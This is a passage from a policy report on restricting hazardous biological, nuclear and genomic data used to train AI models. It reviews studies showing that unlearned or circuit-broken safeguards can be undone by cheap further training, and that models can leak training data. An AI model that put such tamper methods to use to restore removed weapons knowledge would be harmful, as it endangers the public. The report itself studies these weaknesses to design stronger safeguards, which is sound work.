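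A better rule would lift the restrictions automatically, for instance when health authorities in any country confirm that a new virus is spreading between people. The board could then reimpose them for particular datasets if it had good reason. Data released in a false alarm would stay public for good, but a virus that is already infecting people is usually hard to keep secret, and open data saves the most lives in the early weeks of an outbreak. The rule could exclude data from experiments that make the virus more dangerous than the circulating strain, which vaccine makers seldom need first.

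### The burden on open science

Even outside an emergency, restrictions would slow scientists down. They would have to classify their projects, apply for access and work on unfamiliar computers. They might also lose credit. The same Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, points out in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that these committees have only recently learned to reward open code and open weights. Most would not consider a restricted release comparable. The remark concerns a separate proposal from the biosecurity group NTI to manage access to biological AI tools, but it also applies to datasets. Funders could help by counting a deposit in a trusted research environment as a publication.

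Controls on data could also allow more openness. If the data needed to restore a dangerous ability is hard to get, a developer has less reason to withhold a filtered model's weights. Bloomfield and colleagues add that common standards for graded data would make it easier to use, since poor standardisation already slows the field. Judd (2026), in a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, argues that the government can safely open its biological data only with managed access. But Judd also warns that combining individually low-risk records can reveal things about a pathogen that no single repository would. A scheme that grades one dataset at a time could miss this risk, as with the alloy data in the Genesis Mission.

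These replies work best if the restricted levels stay small. Rules on sensitive information tend to expand, because officials who restrict too much rarely get blamed for the research they prevent. Bloomfield and colleagues want the board to revisit the levels regularly. It would be safer still if each restriction expired after a few years unless the board renewed it.

### A trial with novices in a laboratory

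Some people doubt that AI adds much to biological danger, and a large experiment gives them some support. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without mid-2025 language models. Everyone could use the internet and did the same biology tasks in a real laboratory. About 5% of those with AI completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

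So few people finished in either group (about four and five) that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Those with AI help did somewhat better on most individual tasks, though this too could be chance. Language models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025.

The trial is only partly relevant to the BDL proposal, which is about a different kind of model. A chatbot can explain a laboratory method to a beginner, whereas a model trained on viral data might help an expert choose which design to test. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the proposal's main authors, told Axios that the concern is not about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. A better design might help a trained virologist a lot, but it would be of little use to a novice who struggles with basic laboratory work. To measure the benefit to experts, researchers would need a trial in which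 experienced biologists use specialised models for a harmless task, such as improving an industrial enzyme.

The distinction may not last, because scientists are combining biological models with general AI agents, as Bloomfield and colleagues note in Science. An agent that can run a specialised model and explain its results would make the model useful to people with less training. They would still have to do the laboratory work, though, and the trial showed how hard that is for beginners.

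### What governments did in 2026

No government appears to have adopted the levels. The closest thing to official attention is a discussion of the proposal in the October study, which researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute worked on.

In the United States, the main new rules control experiments. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, bars federal funding for research that makes a pathogen more dangerous in certain ways and could seriously harm society. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even research that designs new biological agents, unless a country or organisation of concern is involved. The White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

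The policy bars much the same experiments that would produce level 4 data, so federally funded laboratories should create less of it. Scientists doing related research that remains allowed must submit a plan to reduce the risks, and the plan can include limits on sharing information. But the policy does not sort existing datasets or set rules for who may train a model on them. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

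Under the policy, agencies can request a faster review for research that responds to a declared public health emergency or is critical to national security. This provision has the weakness identified in the COVID-19 essay, that a declaration can come late. In 2020 the US government declared its emergency on 31 January, three weeks after the genome was published.

In November the White House added a policy requiring anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), the duties fall on the suppliers and their customers and not necessarily on developers of AI models. Screening has an advantage over grading data because it applies however the customer came up with the sequence. But it does nothing about a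 supplier that refuses to take part, so the two measures could back each other up.

Congress has been more interested in making biological data available than in restricting it. The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 11 June, would have the Energy Department create a single entry point to federal and other biological datasets. The bill's closest provision to the BDL proposal is a requirement for "tiered levels of cybersecurity safeguards and access controls". But its sponsors talk mostly about privacy and keeping the data from China, and tiers designed for those purposes could leave a virus dataset unrestricted for American users. NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act of 2026* (2026), a fact sheet from a congressional commission on biotechnology, describes a companion proposal to set standards for preparing data for AI. Those standards could easily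 require a label giving each dataset's risk level, but the fact sheet does not mention one.

Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could write a first version of the rules without waiting for Congress, as it once did for research on human subjects. Such rules would apply only to scientists it funds, but those scientists produce much of this functional data. A few years of grants would also show how often the levels hinder ordinary research.

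## Filtering and unlearning in language models

The databases behind Evo 2 and ESM3 label each sequence by species, so the developers could find the viruses fairly easily. Hazardous text is harder to find in a language model's training data, which contains hundreds of millions of web pages and other documents, because it may appear in the middle of a harmless passage. A developer can filter out such text before training or use unlearning, which alters a finished model so that it no longer shows the chosen knowledge. In experiments since 2024, filtering has mostly worked better. *Deep Ignorance*, the most thorough study, reported in 2025 that filtered models resisted learning the hazardous knowledge through up to 300 million tokens of further training on the kind of text that had been removed.

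### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Unlearning is the older idea in AI safety. Its best-known test comes from *The WMDP Benchmark*, in which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced a set of questions for measuring hazardous knowledge and a method for removing it. They hoped a company could offer the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users, such as virologists.

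The published version of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge that precedes or is closely related to dangerous details, but not the details themselves. The team had the set checked against ITAR and the EAR before release, and withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive. Models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for the sensitive ones.

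The method became known as RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations, and each layer of the model works on the numbers from the layer before. RMU trains the model a little further to push the activations for hazardous text in a random direction, so that later layers receive nonsense, and to keep the activations for ordinary text close to what they were.

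An early version, which pushed the activations towards those of a novice, cut the biology score of a model with 7 billion weights from 65.5% to 29.3%, and that of a model with 34 billion weights from 76.3% to 30.9%. Guessing would score 25%. On a broad test of general knowledge, the smaller model lost 1.5 percentage points and the larger one 3.9. Losses were much greater in subjects close to the target, and the smaller model lost a lot of its knowledge of introductory virology. The team did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because it was unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability.

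Li and colleagues also tried to recover the removed knowledge with an automated attack. It succeeded against the original 34-billion-parameter model in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500. They took this as a sign that unlearning was resilient, though they had tried only two prompts.

The knowledge was mostly still there, as Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found later that year. Suppose a model has unlearned the dates of several hundred historical events. A tester teaches it some of the dates again and then asks about the others. Nobody can work out when the World Health Organization was founded from the date of an unrelated treaty, so if the model now gets it right, the date must have been in the weights all along. Deeb and Roger measured

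recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining) / (accuracy of the original model after the same retraining)

and found at least 88% for every method they tried, including RMU. This overstates the recovery somewhat, because even a model that had forgotten everything would get a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, or 79% of the original's lead over guessing. That is still most of the knowledge.

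*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) reports an unlearning method that gives lower WMDP scores than RMU on two small models and retains slightly more general knowledge. But RMU's scores were also low, and a low score does not show whether the facts are gone or only hidden.

### Deep Ignorance: leaving the text out

If later training mostly hides knowledge, a developer might do better to leave it out of the training data from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training several language models from scratch, with and without text on hazardous biology. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and the UK government's AI Security Institute.

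The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of technical terms that another language model had drawn from 24,453 papers related to the WMDP biology questions. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier separated the remaining documents that were about hazardous biology from those that merely used some of the same terms. A newspaper report on a hospital outbreak, for example, might contain several of the terms and still pass. Building and running the filter added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

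The team preferred to remove too much rather than too little. A later paper on a rival method reported that, at a setting that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents the classifier flagged were hazardous. A developer with a limited supply of good scientific text might not want to lose the harmless ones.

All the models had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once to reach that total, so they differed from the unfiltered model essentially only in their data.

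A model can score 46% on the WMDP biology questions just by choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge on a subset of 868 questions that other models could not answer from the options alone. In a second test, of 1,076 questions, they presented each option separately and checked which one the model rated most probable.

| Filter | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability |
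|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list, then classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |

The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. The average barely changed, and the small rise in the bottom row may be due to chance or to the text that replaced the removed documents.

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did no better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, the filter removed only about 42% of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, perhaps because the filtered models could still use ordinary biology to rule out some wrong answers. The team had trained the unfiltered model only until it scored 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, so its knowledge was limited, and a stronger model would have more for a filter to remove.

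The team also tried to improve on filtering by training the models on false biology written by another model. This did not help much and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology, possibly because even false text familiarised them with the vocabulary.

### How long the ignorance lasts

Tamper resistance is the amount of further training a safeguard can withstand before the removed ability returns. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on the hazardous papers for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, more than in any earlier study they knew of. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training.

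The study mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, much as RMU does. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. But further training soon undid it, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, whereas the filtered models learned nothing hazardous from those articles. A company that adapted a circuit-broken model to its own invoices might therefore restore the hazardous knowledge without meaning to.

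The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of the text the models originally trained on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing if someone already had the right data.

O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the harder part. They note that WMDP cost more than $200,000 to make and argue that genuinely dangerous material would be even harder to assemble. The comparison slightly overstates the difficulty, because Li and colleagues give that figure as the cost of writing the questions, and someone retraining a model needs only the papers, which came from PubMed, a public index of medical research.

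### A model can use what it reads

Filtering leaves a model with less knowledge, but the model can still use information in a document as well as an unfiltered one can. Deep Ignorance tested models on 1,000 questions written from the summaries of biology papers, with the relevant summary provided, and the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the summaries, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and access to the text.

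Someone who already has a hazardous paper could read it without a model, although a model might explain the difficult parts. The danger is greater when the model can search the internet and find papers the user would not have known to look for.

The limit can be useful for a company that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a filtered model access to a database of sensitive research only for trusted users. An agency could do the same with restricted reports.

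Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering work, has since warned developers of open models against relying on it, writing in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a time but "won't hold up as model capabilities improve".

### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

Deep Ignorance covered only biology. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment that aimed to remove text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scored every document for harmfulness, and the team trained pairs of models, one with the documents that scored above a threshold and one without them.

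At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points better than guessing and the filter removed 2.9 of those points. The filtered model showed no significant loss in general knowledge, science, programming or prose. The effect is modest, and the model had little of this knowledge to begin with. The team left the question of further training for later work.

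WMDP has no nuclear questions, so the score also doesn't measure how much nuclear weapons knowledge Anthropic's filter removed from the model.

The classifier that did best on test documents, which other AI models had written, needed too much compute to run on everything. Chen and colleagues used it as a second check on documents that a lighter classifier had flagged, but the finished model did slightly better on the hazardous questions than it would have with no filter. They suggest that real documents were too different from the AI-written ones. A laboratory that wants to filter its own archive should therefore test the filter on real reports, and on a small model trained on the filtered data, before relying on it.

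Other companies filter too, but they give few details. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biosecurity text from the training data of the open model it released in August 2025. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for Deep Ignorance, told Fortune that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). Without published scores, outsiders cannot judge whether these filters work better than Anthropic's did.

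### Filtering single words

Removing whole documents is a crude way to filter training data. In 2019 Alec Radford helped train GPT-2, an early language model, on English web pages, and the model still learned some French from stray quotations. A filter that can only keep or remove whole pages would have to discard a long English article to remove one French sentence, or keep both.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a closely related field. A small classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. It used the words on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. The stricter version of the method replaced each marked token with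 a blank and did not train the model to predict it.

They measured the effect by asking how much training an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally badly:

slowdown = (training compute of the filtered model) / (compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss)

For the largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, removing single tokens caused a slowdown of about 7,000 times, and removing whole documents caused one of about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size across the range tested, which started at 61 million weights. The 1.8-billion-weight models trained without medical tokens scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They were slightly worse at biology and no worse at other subjects.

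Someone can train the finished model directly on medical text, so a 7,000-fold slowdown does not make the filter 7,000 times harder to undo. At the largest model size, restoring the knowledge took 13 times as many tokens after filtering as after RMU. When the filter removed whole documents, the ratio was only 1.5, a much smaller advantage than Deep Ignorance found. It is hard to say why the two studies disagree, because they removed different subjects from models of different sizes and compared filtering with different safeguards.

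The effect of model size on tamper resistance is also unsettled. Rathi and Radford needed less text, as a share of the original training, to restore larger models, which is the opposite of the result for protein models.

A filtered model can still learn to recognise and refuse questions about the missing subject. Rathi and Radford found that the model trained without medical tokens learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered one did, while still answering ordinary questions. The model trained without medical documents, however, refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The filtered models also had trouble distinguishing topics within medicine, such as neurology and infectious disease. If the same holds for nuclear engineering, a developer could teach a filtered model to refuse the whole subject but might struggle to make exceptions for reactor safety.

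### Putting knowledge in a removable part

Filtering produces one model for all users. Several teams have instead tried to collect the sensitive knowledge in one part of a model during training, so that the developer can delete that part from the public version and keep it in the version for approved users.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They reserved a small part of each layer. When the model read a biology article, only the reserved weights could change, and when it read certain other articles, the reserved weights were switched off so that the rest learned to manage without them. After training, the team set the reserved weights to zero. It then measured how much further training on biology would bring each version back to the level of an ordinary model:

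| How the team removed biology | Biology text needed to restore it |
|---|---|
| RMU, after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment too | 92 million tokens |
| Deleting the reserved weights | 92 million tokens |

The removable part therefore lasted about as long as filtering, though it made training 5% to 6% less efficient.

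Its main advantage is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. After they deleted the reserved part of the model, the rest performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The reserved part had already started to specialise in Spanish, so it absorbed most of what the model learned from the unlabelled stories.

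Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects with GRAM, a method that adds a separate module for each one. They trained a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. Each module can be switched on or off, so one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

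Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering when every document was labelled, and much better when only half were. In the half-labelled case, the GRAM model performed as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model given 60% of the training, compared with 85% for the filtered model. A lower figure means better removal. Removal became more complete as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

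The evidence on tamper resistance is more limited, because the team tested it with only about half a million tokens of further training for each subject. That training reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method, but not most of the effect of GRAM. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which Anthropic wrote with some of the researchers, says that Anthropic has not used GRAM in any Claude model and may never use it.

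### What this means for controlled data

In the experiments, leaving data out consistently worked better than trying to remove it later. An agency should therefore treat the decision to train on controlled data as close to permanent. If a laboratory discovers that a restricted report was in the training data by mistake, unlearning might make the model less likely to repeat it in everyday use. But unlearning would not justify moving the weights out of the enclave, and the laboratory would still have to go back to a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the report.

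Filtering out secret data is far more durable than Deep Ignorance suggests, because outsiders do not have the missing data to retrain the model. The exception is anything the model can infer without that data.

Unlearning looks worse than filtering. Deeb and Roger showed that teaching a model some of the removed facts can bring back others. If an agency trained a model on a secret archive, applied unlearning and released the weights, someone might recover facts that were still secret by training the model on documents the government later declassified. Nobody has tested this with real archives, but Deeb and Roger did something close to it with historical dates.

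With GRAM, at least, it would be unsafe to train a model on secrets, delete the removable module and publish the rest. In the 800-million-weight test, the general weights also learned from about half of the batches of specialist text, because that improved the model's performance. Deleting the module does not remove whatever those weights learned from that text. This hardly matters for published virology papers, but if the text were classified, a classification officer could not certify that the remaining weights were free of secrets.

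A simpler design is to finish training the general model on public data and then train a small add-on, called an adapter, inside the enclave. The general model cannot leak secrets it was never trained on, and the agency can delete the adapter at any time. In Roland and colleagues' tests, adapters matched GRAM when every document had a label, and government files usually carry markings that could serve as labels.

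Switching on all four adapters at once lowered performance in every subject, whereas GRAM's modules worked well together. If a department gave each secret programme its own adapter, an analyst who needed to connect facts from several programmes might therefore get poor answers. The department might do better to train adapters only for the combinations that people often need, and use retrieval for the others.

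### Nuclear knowledge, materials and larger models

There is very little evidence on nuclear knowledge. GRAM's nuclear module was trained on public physics papers, some from the Energy Department's repository, and the team measured only how well the model predicted such text. None of these studies tested whether a filtered model was less able to help with a nuclear weapon. The NNSA helped Anthropic build a classifier for nuclear conversations, but it does not measure what a model's weights contain. The agency could write a nuclear equivalent of WMDP, with public questions on neighbouring subjects and a secret set to check that the public ones are a good proxy.

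None of the experiments tried to remove knowledge of materials, and doing so may be harder. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It did not reliably protect against toxic language, which depends less on particular facts. A secret recipe for one alloy is a precise fact, but how heating and cooling affect strength is a general pattern found in thousands of ordinary papers. A model trained without the recipe could therefore still guess it fairly well. Filtering single tokens might help by hiding only the sentences on heat treatment and keeping the rest of a paper on an alloy, although numbers elsewhere in the paper could still reveal some of the treatment.

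Researchers could safely test whether filtering protects materials data by using a harmless example, such as the steel in kitchen knives. They could remove every description of the steel's heat treatment from the training data, train a model on the rest, and ask it to suggest a treatment. If its answers were nearly as good as those of an unfiltered model, filtering would offer little protection for materials data of this kind.

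The largest model in the published filtering experiments had 6.9 billion weights, a tenth as many as the largest model the weapons laboratories have used for Chandler. Larger models are better at reasoning from the data left after filtering and at using documents they find. Multiple-choice scores from small models are weak evidence about either ability. An agency that plans to rely on a filter would need to test it on a model about as capable as the one it intends to release, both with and without a search tool.

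## US rules for models trained on human genetic data

The nuclear secrecy and export rules don't make clear whether restrictions on training data also apply to a model's weights. Two newer US rules address this for human genetic data. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's medical research agency, restricts any generative model trained on its controlled-access genomes. The Justice Department, which limits sales of Americans' personal data to China and five other countries, instead bases its restrictions on whether a model can reveal the data.

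### The NIH notice

NIH keeps many research volunteers' genomes in repositories that scientists must apply to use. Approved users sign an agreement not to share the data, or anything derived from it, with people outside the approved project without NIH's written permission.

In March 2025 NIH applied this agreement to AI. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) classes generative models, including their weights, as "Data Derivatives". Until NIH issues further guidance, approved users

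- may train a generative model on the data if NIH has approved that use;
- may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users;
- may not keep the model after the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project.

They also may not paste the data into a public AI tool.

NIH's reason is that a model might disclose the data. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months later, NIH warned that generative models may "memorize and leak underlying data" and asked about attacks that work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. Such an attack could harm a volunteer even if the model never repeated any of their genome. For example, if everyone in the study had the same stigmatised illness, the attack would reveal that the volunteer had it.

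NIH does not require evidence that a particular model leaks its training data, so it treats a model that memorised nothing the same as one that can reproduce genomes. This rule is crude but easy to follow, and NIH could impose it without a new law because the scientists had already signed the agreement. The notice covers only generative models and does not define them, so a model that only estimates a patient's risk of heart disease may fall outside it.

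NIH called the limits a temporary pause and asked the public how to prevent leaks without holding back research. The consultation closed in July 2025, and the responses are in NIH's *Previously Released Compiled Public Comments*. NIH does not appear to have issued the promised guidance, so the pause still seems to be in force.

### The Justice Department rule

The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to US Sensitive Personal Data and Government Related Data* (2025) took effect in April 2025 as Part 202 of Title 28 of the federal regulations. It covers commercial deals that would give "countries of concern" or "covered persons" access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. The countries of concern are China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. *Myth Busters*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes covered persons as certain foreign companies and foreign individuals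 located in those countries.

The bulk threshold for genomic data is 100 Americans over 12 months. For data on proteins, gene activity and chemical changes that affect gene activity, it is 1,000. Removing names does not exempt the data, because the Justice Department believes foreign governments may be able to identify people anyway. The department kept the thresholds low partly because a buyer could combine small purchases. If 50 American companies each sold the same buyer genomic data on 99 people, the buyer could have data on nearly 5,000.

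Citizenship matters less under this rule than under the deemed export rules. A Chinese citizen who lives in Germany is generally not a covered person. Someone who lives in China counts as a US person while visiting the United States, unless the department has designated that person individually. A company may not arrange a visit to evade the rule.

CustomsMobile's *Prohibited data-brokerage transactions*, a copy of the regulation last checked for updates in February 2026, includes the department's example of how the rule applies to a chatbot. An American subsidiary of a company based in a country of concern trains a chatbot on bulk health data about Americans, and the chatbot can reproduce that data in its answers. The subsidiary sells subscriptions worldwide, including to its parent company. Although the subsidiary never sells the dataset, the department treats the subscriptions as a banned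 form of data brokerage because the parent could get the data by asking the chatbot for it.

A second example involves an online gambling company that uses an algorithm to identify impulsive customers. The department's draft described the training data as "contained in the algorithm". A commenter called this inaccurate, and the department agreed and deleted the phrase. The department also confirmed that a company may license a model that cannot reveal its training data, and that access to an algorithm trained on sensitive data is not, by itself, access to the data.

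A developer can at least test what a model reveals, so this rule is easier to apply than the nuclear secrecy rules, which also cover whatever the weights contain.

### What the developer must know

Selling a model that can reveal the genetic data it was trained on is illegal only if the developer acts "knowingly", which includes cases where the developer did not know that the model could reveal the data but reasonably should have. The Department of Justice will consider how sophisticated the developer is and how large and sensitive the dataset is. A major AI company that trained a model on a million genomes would struggle to argue that it did not know models can memorise training data, though a small clinic that adapted a ready-made model might have a stronger case.

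This standard is milder than the strict civil liability under the export rules, and it gives developers a reason to test their models. If the department punished companies only for leaks they knew about, they would be safer not looking for them.

But the rule does not specify how much a model must leak. Suppose a model trained on 5,000 Americans' genomes reveals part of one of those genomes once every 100,000 answers, from a different person each time. A customer in Shanghai who asks a million questions would get data on about ten people, far below the threshold of 100. Reaching 100 would take about ten million questions, which a computer program could ask.

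The chatbot example leaves unclear whether to count all 5,000 people in the training data or only those whose data the customer could extract. Counting only the people whose data could be extracted fits better with a rule about access, but the developer would have to estimate how many people's data a determined attacker could obtain. Counting everyone would be simpler and stricter.

### One model under both rules

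Suppose a Boston company uses its own money to train a generative model on the controlled-access genomes of 5,000 Americans, with NIH's approval. The model predicts how genetic variants affect the heart, but tests show that it sometimes reproduces parts of the volunteers' genomes.

| What the company wants to do | NIH notice | Justice Department rule |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model in Boston | Allowed, if NIH approved this use | Allowed |
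| Give the weights to a university in Ohio | Only if the recipients are collaborators and approved users | Allowed |
| Put the weights online for free | Forbidden | Probably not covered, because nobody pays |
| Sell subscriptions to a hospital in Germany | Probably forbidden | Allowed if the contract forbids reselling the data to countries of concern or covered persons |
| Sell subscriptions to a hospital in Shanghai | Probably forbidden | Forbidden if the model can reveal data in bulk |
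| Keep the model after the project ends | Forbidden | Allowed |

The NIH entries for subscriptions are marked "probably" because the notice bans sharing the model but does not specify whether answering outsiders' questions counts as sharing. NIH already allows something similar in a few cases. For example, scientists can upload people's genetic data to one NIH-backed imputation server, which fills in gaps by comparing the data with a reference panel of other people's genomes. The server returns encrypted results and deletes the uploaded data after seven days.

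In a draft policy, NIH (2025) asked whether to let approved users run such servers themselves. They would have to protect the underlying genomes from attack and meet NIH's security standards, and a federal agency would have to fund or operate the server. NIH could set similar conditions for generative models, so that outsiders could use a model without getting its weights. The Boston company would not qualify unless an agency paid for its server.

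If the company retrained the model on its own customers' genomes, the NIH notice would no longer apply. The Justice Department's rule would still restrict the sale to Shanghai, but the company could probably give the same leaky model to a Chinese university as part of an unpaid research project. The department has said that a shared interest in research, or the chance to write a paper together, generally doesn't count as payment. This exception protects ordinary scientific collaboration, but giving the model away doesn't reduce the harm to someone whose genome leaks.

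The rule also exempts work done under a federal grant, even if private donors help fund it. NIH has separately barred institutions in countries of concern from its controlled-access repositories, which covers part of that gap.

### Objections from researchers and developers

NIH's ban on keeping a model destroys useful work. If the Boston company deletes its model, another team cannot check the results or adapt the model to a different disease. That team can apply for the genomes and train a new model, but it has to pay to repeat the computing and may not get the same result. AMIA (2026), an American association of medical informatics specialists, urged NIH to explicitly support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access environments. NIH could store finished models in a trusted research environment where other approved users could test them.

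The draft policy on controlled-access data drew broader objections. It would require repositories to use a standard such as NIST SP 800-171, a set of federal security requirements. Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at the University of California San Diego, supported protecting participants but called it disproportionate to require full compliance from every institution that handles the data. Tapert wrote that the standard was meant for controlled unclassified information that could affect national security, whereas most of these datasets have had identifying details removed. Lucina Uddin of the University of California Los Angeles wrote that scientists with fewer resources cannot readily meet the requirements, which "effectively prevents data sharing". NIH (2026) published both comments. The AAMC, which represents medical colleges, objected that the draft was not based on risk.

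These critics have a good point about cost, but removing names from genomes gives people limited protection. Someone can sometimes identify the person a genome came from by combining it with medical records or public databases. The Justice Department gave this answer to researchers who wanted an exemption for data without names.

The department also relied on a small 2024 study in which the Science and Technology Policy Institute predicted little disruption to research. The institute found only one active US clinical trial that had more than 100 participants, collected the relevant kinds of data and had a site in China. But that count does not show how many developers will avoid releasing a model abroad because they cannot tell whether it leaks its training data.

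AI developers raised that problem in their comments. One commenter argued that researchers are still studying how to stop models from reproducing sensitive data, and asked the department to require actual knowledge in cases involving AI. Another complained that the chatbot example assumes the model will leak data, and feared the rule would cover any technology vulnerable to attack. The department replied that the comments were too vague to act on. It also declined to create a safe harbour, a set of precautions that would protect a company from liability, because practices vary widely between industries.

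The department had good reason to refuse an exemption that would reward companies for not testing. But it could have specified a reasonable test without promising immunity to every developer whose model passes. Developers can request an advisory opinion on a particular model, though this helps companies with lawyers more than small laboratories. Published opinions might gradually give all developers a standard.

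Delay is becoming more awkward for NIH. In October, NIH (2026) announced a joint effort with the Energy Department and the research organisation Biohub to prepare biomedical data for models that predict how cells respond to disease and treatment. If any of these models are generative and trained on controlled-access genomes, the current notice would stop the teams from releasing them.

### What would carry over to nuclear and materials data

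The Energy Department could borrow NIH's basic approach for data it gives to outside partners. It could add a clause to the Genesis Mission contracts that treats a model's weights like the data it was trained on unless the department agrees otherwise in writing. A university that trained a model on restricted alloy measurements would know that it could not post the weights online and had to delete them or return them to an enclave when the project ended.

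A clause like this works only where the government supplies the data or pays for the work. It would not help the Colorado company that wants to train a model on its own composite measurements. That company would need the Commerce or State Department to clarify the export rules.

The Justice Department's test would be much harder to apply to weapons data, because weapons rules cover know-how as well as individual records. Under that test, the Colorado company could sell its model anywhere as long as the model never repeated a measurement, even if it could help someone make a missile part.

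Testing whether a model reveals its training data is not enough even for genetic data, because the rule is meant to do more than protect individuals. The department also fears that other governments could use Americans' biological data to develop bioweapons or train AI for military purposes. An American company may save such a government the work of training a model by selling it a finished one, and the rule allows the sale as long as the model does not reveal its data. To address that danger, the department would need a separate test of what the model can do.

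Other parts of the genetic data rules would also work poorly for weapons data. A threshold of 100 people makes sense when each record adds a little to the harm, but a single document could reveal a weapon design. The exception for unpaid research would also be hard to justify for warhead data. NIH's draft would let volunteers agree to share their genomes openly if their institution judged the risk very low, but nobody can consent to the release of weapons data on behalf of everyone a nuclear weapon might kill.

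The knowledge standard could be useful, though, for a general model trained on public text, where strict liability is harshest. Judging the developer by what it should have known would be fairer, if the government explained what to test for.

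## Protecting the weights of a model trained on sensitive data

Laws and contracts about sharing a model restrain only people who intend to obey them. Someone who doesn't could steal the weights, get the model to reproduce its training text, or use the model with permission and keep the answers. AI companies and governments have paid most attention to stolen weights, and a widely used scale measures how well a developer guards against theft.

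### RAND's five security levels

The scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, in which the research organisation RAND (2024) defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should probably stop. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from hacking to bribing staff.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the protections |
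|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Standard commercial security products |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights only on servers, and outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, and two independent layers of defence |
| 4 | Most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers |
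| 5 | The few operations that the most capable states care about most | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, and eight layers |

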